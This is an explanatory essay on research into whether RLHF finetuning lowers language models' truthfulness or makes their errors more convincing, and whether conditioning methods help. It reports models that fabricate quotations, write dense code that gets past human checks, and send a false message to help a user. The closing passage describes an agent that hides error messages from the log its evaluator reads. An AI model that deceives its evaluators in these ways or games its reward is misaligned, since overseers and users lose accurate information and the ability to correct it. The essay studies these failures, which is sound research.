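# How RL finetuning changes truthfulness and persuasiveness in language models, and whether conditioning helps

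## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Developers make most current chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning (RL) finetuning. They take a language model that already writes fluent answers, score its outputs, and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more common. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score derives from human judgements of which answers are better. People judge an answer partly by whether it is true and partly by whether it convinces or pleases them, and a convincing or pleasing answer can be false. Researchers have measured whether models make more or fewer true claims after this training, and whether people believe them more readily. They have also asked whether another method could produce high-scoring answers with less loss of truthfulness.

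### One answer and one reader

In a science-fiction story several thousand words long, the Earth is governed by the Belphins, who are robots. A language model that has to choose whether they are "robots" or "an alien race" picks the alien race, and supports its choice by quoting a speech about coming from beyond the stars. A reader who has three minutes with the story and the model's argument decides that the argument "provides the evidence needed".

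The case comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who compared a model's answers before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model gave the same wrong answer with an irrelevant quotation, and the reader noticed.

*Truthfulness* is how often a model's claims are true, so measuring it requires a standard for what is true. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish et al., 2021) supplied the one used here, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Three to five people read each text without a time limit, and the correct answer to each question was decided by a majority vote of these readers and the question's writer. Other workers had 45 seconds per question, and on half of the questions most of them chose a wrong answer. A hurried reader needs help with such questions, and the help most readily available to the Belphin reader was the model's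 own argument.

*Honesty*, by contrast, is whether a model's claims match what the model itself takes to be true. "Takes to be true" is shorthand for something researchers can look for, such as an internal signal that tracks the right answer, or the answer the same model gives in other settings. The Belphin answer is false, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the story, guessed or knowingly misstated it. A guess is plausible, because a later review of the experiment's code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training runs cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer held enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers never received the story. When the reviewers used full stories and a newer model in one of the experiment's settings, training raised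 accuracy, but they did not repeat the tests with human readers. The Belphin case therefore illustrates the terms well but is weak evidence about how common such answers are.

*Persuasiveness* is how far an output moves people towards the position it argues for. *Approval* is how often evaluators rate an output as correct or good, whether or not it is. The Belphin argument persuaded its reader and won approval, and the two nearly coincide in tests of this kind. But *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, can earn approval without changing the user's opinion.

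### From probabilities to rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.2, the two-token answer has probability 0.1. A model is in this sense a probability distribution over texts, and Korbak (2024) builds his account of finetuning on this view in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. The model's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, determine the distribution. Pretraining sets the weights so that text from the internet becomes probable. That text contains falsehoods, so the model can reproduce those too.

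Developers usually then train the model on examples of questions with good answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this as the first step of RLHF. The *starting model* is the model just before RL finetuning begins. For the Belphin question, it was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 531 examples to write an answer with an argument for it.

Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Human raters are too slow and expensive to score every output during training, so developers train a *reward model* to predict the score that people would give. It is usually a language model adapted to output a single number. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives answers A and B the rewards r_A and r_B and puts the probability that people prefer A at

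P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method from a statistical standpoint, notes that the comparisons can only reveal differences in reward, because adding 10 to every reward leaves each prediction unchanged. No reward value separates true answers from false ones. Lambert adds that the chosen answer in a pair is often just better than its rival, and both may be wrong.

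Next, in the RL finetuning itself, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Whether an answer is true affects these changes only through its score. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The score is a *proxy reward*, meaning that it stands in for what the developer wants. Often it does this indirectly, by approximating another proxy. Wen and colleagues distinguish the correctness of an answer, the ratings that people give under time pressure, and the automated score that imitates such ratings during training. Errors can arise both when people rate the answers and when the score imitates their ratings. *Goodhart's law* describes the general danger that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stood for once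 someone optimises it.

Developers commonly limit how far RL finetuning moves a model from its starting point by adding a *KL penalty* to the training objective. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, which compares the probability the current model gives an output with the probability the starting model would have given it. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, taken over the current model's outputs and measured in nats. At a divergence of one nat, the model typically gives its outputs about 2.7 times the probability they had at the start. A coefficient sets how strong the penalty is. A high coefficient keeps the model close to the starting model, with little gain in reward, while a low one lets the reward determine how the model changes. Because the penalty has no term for truth, it preserves the starting model's good and bad habits alike.

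### Getting a high score without rewarding the model

*Conditioning* means restricting a model's outputs to those that reach a target score, by selecting samples or by stating the target in the input. In *best-of-n*, a program draws n answers, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. With a *score threshold*, it keeps drawing until an answer reaches a set level. Neither method changes the weights, but both use more compute at the time of use because each delivered answer requires several drafts. An instruction in the prompt, such as a request for a convincing argument, also leaves the weights unchanged. It relies on what the model has already learned about convincing text and does not guarantee a particular score.

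*Conditional training* changes the model's weights. The developer labels each training text with its score, trains the model to predict the text given the label, and later puts the label for a high score in front of the prompt when using the model. Korbak applied this method as early as pretraining. The model learns to imitate both high-scoring and low-scoring text and receives no reward for preferring either. *Rejection sampling*, as Lambert uses the term, falls between conditioning and RLHF. As in best-of-n, a program generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and picks the best, but the developer then trains the model to imitate those answers, so the weights come to reflect the selection.

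An invented example illustrates the differences. Suppose the starting model has only three possible answers to the Belphin question, with the probabilities and scores below. The other columns give each answer's probability under several methods, with RL finetuning run to its limit without a KL penalty.

| Answer | True? | Score | Starting model | Best-of-2 | Best-of-16 | Threshold of 1 | RL finetuning |
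|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An alien race", irrelevant quotation | No | 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Robots", plain reason | Yes | 1 | 30% | 39% | 3% | 60% | 0% |
| "An alien race", apt-looking quotation | No | 3 | 20% | 36% | 97% | 40% | 100% |

In the best-of-2 column, the top-scoring answer wins 36% of the time, because two draws both miss it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The lowest-scoring answer wins only if both draws land on it, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That leaves 39% for the true answer. Mild selection thus raises truthfulness from 30% to 39%, while heavy selection with the same model and scores cuts it to 3%. A threshold of 1 doubles truthfulness, and a threshold of 3 would reduce it to zero, as unrestrained RL finetuning eventually does. If the true answer and the apt-looking false one swapped scores, every method in the table would raise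 truthfulness.

Best-of-n and the threshold are both *reweighting* methods, meaning that they multiply each output's starting probability by a function of its score alone. Best-of-2 multiplies the three probabilities in the table by 0.5, 1.3 and 1.8. Two answers with the same score get the same multiplier, even if one is true and the other false. RL finetuning does not necessarily do this, because changing the model's weights alters the probabilities of many answers at once.

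### How researchers measure each property

For open-ended text, researchers split an output into separate claims and have people or another model check each one against reliable sources. Truthfulness is then the share of claims that the sources support. This measure doesn't account for omissions, so a text can mislead readers even if every claim passes the check.

Question sets with an answer key are cheaper and easier to repeat. The widely used TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people may answer falsely because of common misconceptions. Noncommittal answers count as truthful, so a model can score well by being evasive, and researchers have to report informativeness separately. Multiple-choice sets such as QuALITY require a definite answer, but only the final choice is graded. Wen and colleagues would give full marks to a model that picked "robots" and supported it with a fabricated quotation.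 QuALITY's answer key also depends on human judgment. When Pang and colleagues brought in new readers with no time limit, the majority's answer matched the key on 93.5% of the sampled questions.

Honesty is harder to measure because the researcher needs some evidence of what the model takes to be true, apart from what it states. One method trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. But the probe may instead learn some other feature that correlated with truth in its training examples.

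Researchers measure persuasiveness as belief change by asking people how much they agree with a claim, showing them the model's text, and asking again. A control group reads something unrelated or nothing, and researchers subtract its change from the readers' change to remove shifts that would have happened anyway. They usually collect the second rating within minutes, so it is poor evidence of what people will believe a month later.

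The other common measure is the rate at which people accept wrong answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers rated their confidence that the model was right from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers calculated the rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that a difference in accuracy could not distort the comparison. The rate still depends on the readers and their time limit, and someone with an hour to spend on the Belphin story would probably have found the robots in it.

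Approval, the share of all answers that evaluators mark as correct or good, is the simplest measure to collect. It rises when a model makes fewer errors and also when its errors become harder to spot, and a developer cannot tell from approval alone which has happened.

### Persuasion in the service of truth

A model can be persuasive without being bad. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the chosen answer matched the answer key, regardless of the quality of the argument. On the questions about stories, correctness rose, but the explanations were generally unconvincing and left readers unsure. A true answer does little good to a reader who cannot see why it is true. A good argument for a true answer brings people to conclusions they would have missed in three minutes, and rewarding persuasiveness also rewards truth wherever true positions are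 easier to argue for than false ones.

Raising a model's persuasiveness score could therefore increase its truthfulness, decrease it or leave it unchanged. The question is which of these happens, and whether the result depends on using RL finetuning or conditioning to raise the score.

This question comes from the December 2022 comments on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, wrote that a toy model under discussion led directly to the conclusion that "fine-tuning always trades off truthfulness and persuasion, but conditioning can improve both", and this made him wary of the toy model.

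## Does training on human preferences lower truthfulness?

In ordinary preference training, people compare replies to requests that range from recipes and essays to factual questions, so the reward measures general approval rather than truth or persuasion specifically. Some researchers who tested models before and after this training found a clear fall in truthfulness, while others found gains. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the size of the models, the training steps compared and the way the studies count a model that declines to answer.

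### A fall in small models

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) put four open models through the usual training steps and tested them along the way. The models were Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. Anthropic's public collection of conversations supplied the training data, which consisted of about 100,000 prompts, each with one reply that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected.

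The researchers first used supervised finetuning to train each model to reproduce the chosen replies. They then trained the finetuned models further in two separate ways. One was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RL algorithm, with a reward model that agreed with the human raters on 69% of unseen pairs. The other was DPO (direct preference optimization), which uses no separate reward model and directly trains the language model to raise the probability of chosen replies relative to rejected ones.

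Li and colleagues measured truthfulness with all 817 TruthfulQA questions in multiple-choice form. Each question had four or five options, and the model had to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and both training methods. The paper does not specify whether this means 25 percentage points or a quarter of the original accuracy, but the second is much more likely because the preceding sentence reports a relative change. It gives a 31% improvement on an ethics test, where the average error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. That is an average drop of about 17.5 points, or 31% of the original rate. Calculated the same way, a 25% fall would take a model from, say, 40% accuracy to 30%.

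Supervised finetuning, which came before any RL, caused most of the fall in truthfulness in Li and colleagues' headline figure. They mark PPO and DPO as harmful to truthfulness too. A developer who skipped RL and conditioned the supervised model with best-of-n would still be sampling from a model that had already become less truthful by most of that amount.

Imitating preferred replies can lower truthfulness because a preferred reply only has to be judged better than the alternative. In one pair that the researchers flag as harmful, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States, and neither reply names one. One says there is a lot of candy, and the other claims the sales data are not public. The researchers also estimated how much each training example contributed to the change in truthfulness. In the supervised finetuning of the largest Pythia model, a small number of examples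 accounted for most of the estimated effect, which suggests that filtering the data could reduce the damage.

Part of the measured fall may come from the test itself. Repeating an option word for word requires a model to follow instructions as well as recognise the truth, and before any training the smallest Pythia model repeated one of the options only 91.8% of the time. Answers can also be ambiguous. When asked whether more people are alive today than have died in the past, a model in one of the paper's sample answers gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of the opposite claim. Whether that answer is right depends on whether the grader goes by the number or the text.

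### Gains in larger models

Two of the first large RLHF projects had reported the opposite result in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and had people rate free-form answers to TruthfulQA. In the introduction, they claim that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they call the improvements "small but significant". They also report that one version of the smallest model, with 1.3 billion weights, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

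The improvement also appeared outside TruthfulQA. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should only contain information from the input, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. These comparisons are between GPT-3 and the finished model, so they too measure the combined effect of supervised finetuning and RL. But for the supervised step, Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations written by hired contractors, whereas Li and colleagues used replies from a language model.

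*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of RL. The Anthropic team did no supervised training on demonstrations, and before RL they used only a light step that they compare to prompting. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA rose in their large models, and the gain grew with model size, up to 52 billion weights. The larger models also improved on every general language test in the paper except TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The team wrote that they did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty.

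Li and colleagues took their preference data from the collection that Bai and colleagues had built, and both teams used TruthfulQA questions with a single correct option. So neither the source of the preferences nor the broad test format can explain why one team found a fall in truthfulness and the other a gain. The two obvious remaining differences are the supervised step and the size of the models.

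Li and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models because earlier research found no general increase in trustworthiness with size. The Anthropic results are evidence against this, at least for TruthfulQA. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on general language tests but raised those of large models, and they warned against extrapolating from small models. They suggested that the difference may arise because people compared replies written by a 52-billion-parameter model. The largest models therefore trained on text much like their own, while the small ones had to learn from the output of a far more capable model.

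### When the model already has the facts

A model's quiz answers depend on both what it knows and what it is willing to claim. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) removes most of the effect of knowledge by putting the facts in the prompt. It borrows a task from psychology in which the model plays a guide in a forest of mushrooms. A mushroom's taste is the sum of a score for its colour and a score for its pattern. The guide knows the scores and can send one message, such as "Spotted is worth +1", to a tourist who knows none of them and is about to pick one of three mushrooms.

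The guide can send 30 messages, each pairing one of six features with one of five values. Only six are true, so a guide who chose at random would be truthful 20% of the time. True messages don't always help the tourist, who may find a tastier mushroom by following a false one.

The researchers compared two open models, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, with the chat versions their developers released. They ran each model twice, once answering directly and once reasoning in writing first.

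| Model | Way of answering | Truthful, before → after | Helpful, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Directly | 41% → 59% | 51% → 74% |
| Llama 2 70B | After reasoning | 56% → 57% | 87% → 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Directly | 63% → 91% | 61% → 72% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | After reasoning | 55% → 57% | 60% → 83% |

When the models answered directly, the chat versions were more truthful and more helpful. When they reasoned first, the chat versions kept their gain in helpfulness but lost nearly all of their gain in truthfulness. In one case, the best mushroom was red and striped, with red worth +1 and stripes worth nothing. The Llama chat model wrote that it wanted to guide the tourist to that mushroom, then sent the false message "Striped is worth +2". The true message "Red is worth +1" would have served the tourist better, because another mushroom was also striped.

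The table's percentages cover only replies in the required format. Liu and colleagues discarded the rest, which made up about a third or more of the two chat models' replies when they answered directly. The before-and-after pairs are also released products, so the comparison reflects all the training between them and can't show whether RL caused the difference.

In a second experiment, the guide received a ready-made message and could either send it or stay silent. When Mixtral answered directly, 30% of the messages it sent were true before the additional training and 76% were true after it. The original Llama model sent nearly every message, true or false. Its chat version sent none, so the researchers left Llama out of their main analysis. Some measures of truthfulness would have given the silent model a perfect score because it never sent a false message.

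### Counting "I don't know"

The way a test scores refusals can reverse its result. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions before training and gets 50 right. After training, it declines to answer 40, gets 45 right and gets 15 wrong. If a refusal counts as truthful, as in the free-form version of TruthfulQA, the score rises from 50% to 85%. But the share of questions given a true and informative answer falls from 50% to 45%. Among the answers the model gave, the share that are true rises from 50% to 75%. This last measure is the closest to truthfulness as defined here.

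When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were uncertain, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at withholding an answer instead of confidently stating a falsehood. The multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues used doesn't measure this caution, because the model has to pick an option. A model that had learned only to hold back when unsure would therefore improve on the first test but not on the second.

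In experiments on knowledge-heavy questions, *TruthRL* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised finetuning and RL raised accuracy slightly but led to far more made-up answers. Correct and made-up answers can both increase only if the model declines to answer less often. A test that measured only accuracy would show an improvement, even though users would see more false claims.

Whether training teaches a model to guess or abstain depends on what the raters reward. *Truthful AI* (2021) argued that RL from human feedback can produce falsehoods that earn high reward, but can also teach truthfulness if the feedback reliably penalises falsehoods. The early projects took some steps to reward truthfulness. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest reply, which they think contributed to the gain on TruthfulQA. Ouyang and colleagues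 generally had raters skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked. The reward in both projects therefore favoured truthfulness a little more than the phrase "human preferences" suggests, and their gains may not carry over to feedback from people who simply click on the reply they like.

The before-and-after comparisons of preference training described so far all used models built in 2023 or earlier. They show that preference training can raise or lower truthfulness, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current assistants.

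### Confidence after training

A false claim does more harm when a model states it with unwarranted confidence. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to an answer or from the words it uses.

Preference training concentrates probability on fewer outputs. Bai and colleagues noted that models typically have a much narrower range of outputs after RL finetuning. Li and colleagues measured the narrowing with *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. For Llama-7B, perplexity fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after supervised finetuning, and then to 5.72 after PPO or 5.94 after DPO. Outputs also narrowed for the other three models they tested.

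Narrowing can worsen calibration. Suppose a model gives its favourite answers to a set of questions a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. If training raises the probability of those same answers to 90%, they are no more accurate than before, but the model's confidence now exceeds their accuracy by 30 points. A reward encourages this because any probability left on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average reward. In the invented Belphin example, unrestrained RL finetuning raised the probability of one answer from 20% to 100%. It reached 100% because it scored highest, regardless of how uncertain the model was at the start.

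This is a reason to expect overconfidence, but perplexity cannot confirm it, because a model that started out underconfident would become better calibrated as its outputs narrowed. Li and colleagues also measured models continuing passages from a toxicity test, which may differ from answering factual questions. *TruthRL* has more direct evidence that something useful is lost. Before training, taking the majority answer from several samples made the model more accurate and less likely to make things up, but ordinary supervised finetuning and RL reduced this benefit. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, disagreement among its samples can no longer reveal that it is guessing.

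Preference training can also make a model's wording less confident. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that the result could not be predicted accurately, followed by a list of factors such as the cannonball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they told raters to reward "epistemic humility" and the reward model learned to favor hedging. However, the hedged answers were not reliably truthful. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the same model offered several theories from unnamed experts and added that no hard scientific evidence supported them, but it did not reject the false premise. Raters who preferred confident answers could presumably train a model to sound confident just as easily.

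### Training the reward on true and false statements

If general preferences are an uneven guide to truth, a developer might instead train the reward model on statements known to be true or false. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested what else such a reward model learns. They used four datasets, which covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), facts from Wikipedia, school science, and obvious facts and falsehoods generated by language models. On each dataset, they trained Pythia models of three sizes to reward true statements more than false ones. They then used the twelve resulting reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

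In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received the higher average reward, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left. Before training, the researchers had searched the truth data for political content and removed what they found, which was about 2% of the data at most. They also checked whether simple features of wording could explain the result, for example if words such as "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A basic model given only short word sequences reproduced the pattern on the generated facts but not on the other three sets, and the cause remains unknown.

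Differences in truth alone probably don't explain why the truth-trained reward models favoured left-leaning statements. Those statements may have been true more often on a subject such as climate change, but the lean to the left was strongest on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and on the death penalty the right-leaning statements scored higher. The reward models seem to have learned a mixture of truth and other features that went with it, either in the training examples or in the Pythia models' pretraining text.

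Fulay and colleagues did not use these reward models to finetune language models, so they do not show that a chat assistant would acquire the same lean. But RL finetuning optimizes only the score, so if a reward model scores a political position higher, finetuning would reinforce that position along with the facts, even though every example in the reward model's training data was labeled correctly.

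## Does RL finetuning make wrong answers more convincing?

If training makes a model's errors easier to believe, the model can mislead people more often even when its accuracy stays the same. An accuracy test such as TruthfulQA cannot detect this because it doesn't measure whether people believe the answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted far more of the wrong answers after RLHF, although the models had hardly improved at the tasks. The later review of the code casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, but part of the finding still holds.

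### The experiment

Wen and colleagues gave each output a *true reward* of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. But they used PPO to increase the *training reward*, an automated imitation of human ratings. They expected this imitation to share human weaknesses, so a model that learned to exploit it might fool people too, even though no one scored its outputs by hand during training.

This does not always transfer to people. In earlier research, a summarising model learned to score well on an automatic measure of word overlap by writing barely readable summaries. Developers can spot that kind of failure by reading a few outputs, whereas Wen and colleagues were looking for errors that get past a human check.

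For the reading task, the researchers reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The passages average about 5,000 tokens. The model, built on Llama-2-7B, had to choose an option and argue for it. They ran PPO separately with two reward models. The *task-specific* reward model was trained on about 8,500 examples of people judging arguments for answers to such questions. The *general* one was trained on about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

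The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The starting model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which the researchers had first trained on reference solutions. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this checking during training, the researchers gave a program 1 point if it passed the two easiest APPS tests.

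This crude reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, not far below the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Correctness on the full set of tests correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five Upwork freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had the passage on screen and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The remaining evaluators were therefore probably harder to fool than a casual user.

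### What the evaluators accepted

Human evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions for each task. The outputs' correctness barely changed in any of the three training runs, but the evaluators' judgments of them changed a lot.

| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
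| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

If we assume that correctness did not change, the first two columns of figures also show where the extra approval went. Approving any answer raises approval, but it raises the error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is correct. In the programming run, both figures rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to programs that did not work. With the general reward model, wrong answers account for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific one, approved wrong answers rose by almost 11 points as a share of all answers, while approved correct answers fell by about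 5.

Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people could not have produced this pattern alone. The programming percentage represents only nine people, however, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators put in no less effort after the model was finetuned. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the finetuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

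The evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer. On the programming task, they more often chose 75%, perhaps because they knew that code for hard problems can have hidden bugs. The payment scheme for the programming task discouraged them from choosing 50%, so these ratings are not reliable probabilities.

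### How the errors got past people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the chosen answer before training, but looked like real support afterward. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the starting model defended the wrong option with a vague account of how publishers might save money. The trained model defended the same option with a quotation that included named researchers and sums of money. Wen and colleagues classify the quotation as fabricated, but the evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

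The trained model was also more consistent. The starting model sometimes switched from arguing for one option to arguing for the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, the model tended to argue for the same option throughout, and the gaps in its causal reasoning were harder to see. These observations come from selected cases, so they do not show how common each tactic was.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. In one pair of programs, the one written before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the one written after training passed 26.8%. Evaluators easily found the mistake in the first program because it was in a short, separate function. They could not follow the nested loops in the second, so they relied on their own tests and accepted it.

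Measurements of the code support this example. After training, wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complex control flow. They also contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe on the model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. That probe scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. On the model from the RLHF experiment, Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing, even after tuning. The probe may have been too weak, or the model itself may not have distinguished wrong outputs from correct ones, leaving no usable signal to detect.

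### The same training with the true reward

As a control, Wen and colleagues used the runs trained with the true reward, which raised correctness, and had people judge outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the imitation rewards, and approval rose only slightly or fell. When judging programs, the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. So PPO does not automatically make errors more convincing, and the effect depended heavily on what the reward measured.

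The control needs an answer key or a full set of tests, but developers use human feedback largely for tasks that have neither.

### What the model and its judge could not see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wrote the review that ICLR Blogposts published. They had planned to extend the experiment to feedback from AI systems, and began by running the original code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. Each question has two options, so a model that ignores the story and always gives the same letter will be right about half the time.

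The reviewers traced the problem to the code, which cut each story after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. The original model, Llama 2, can accept 4,096 tokens, so it could have read much more. The reviewers gave GPT-4o both versions of each story and asked whether the short one still had enough information to answer the question. This produced their estimate that 86–88% of the examples had lost the necessary information. GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its estimate is credible but not exact.

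The reward models had no access to the story, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Training against them could therefore improve little about the model except how convincing its arguments sounded.

The reviewers then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B because it accepts longer inputs, and had it reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original model had to choose first and then justify its choice. They also gave the reward model a new prompt with instructions for treating quotations according to whether they matched the story word for word. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from 49% before RL finetuning to 72% after it. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

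In another run, the reviewers kept the new model and prompts but cut the story as in the original experiment and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on access to the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference. The reviewers did not test these two changes separately. They had limited computing resources, with each full-story run using eight high-end processors for about three days, and they did not rerun the task-specific or programming experiments.

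They also ran no tests with human evaluators. The review shows that RLHF can raise correctness on this task, but they did not measure how often people accept wrong answers, which is where Wen and colleagues had found their largest effect. At 72% accuracy, 28% of the answers are still wrong, and people might find those more convincing than the errors the model made before training.

Suppose RL finetuning raises accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the acceptance of wrong answers still climbs from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. People would accept a wrong answer on about 24% of all questions before training (51% × 46.7%) and about 20% after (28% × 70.2%). They would accept fewer wrong answers overall, even though the remaining errors were much harder to catch.

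### The reply, and what survives

Wen and his co-authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They still considered the result unintended because they had not prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception. They pointed out that popular RL software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford the computing power that leading laboratories use to avoid this. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate real supervision, in which people have no time to check a long source for every answer.

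The argument about time has some force, because many users never open the source behind an answer, and a reward learned from their reactions would not detect invented quotations. But the evaluators in this experiment had the passage and up to three minutes to look for a quotation. The reward models could not look at all, which made them worse judges than the people they stood in for. The argument also does not justify cutting the story that the model itself received. An overworked judge is easier to fool with a wrong answer, but the model can still find the right one, which is nearly impossible when the story is missing.

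The claim most undermined is Wen and colleagues' description of their set-up as a standard form of RLHF. Their paper does not explain that the code shortened the stories. A table in the appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so even a careful reader could not have worked out from the table what the models actually received.

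The programming result is more reliable, because the code cut off the end of only about a third of the problem descriptions. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. The reviewers did not repeat this experiment with longer limits, so the size of the distortion is unknown. The training reward is a more basic limitation because it relied on two easy tests. Broken programs would be much less likely to score well on twenty varied tests.

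Nobody in this exchange disputes that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The evidence supports the claim that RL finetuning can make errors more convincing when the reward depends on little more than appearances, particularly if the model has no good way to find the truth. These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and cannot show how often commercial training meets these conditions. The reviewers accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has already had this effect in products trained on users' reactions. Repeating the corrected reading experiment with human evaluators would be the most useful next test.

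### Evaluators who see only part of the facts

The incentive can arise without a coding mistake. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when evaluators see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it.

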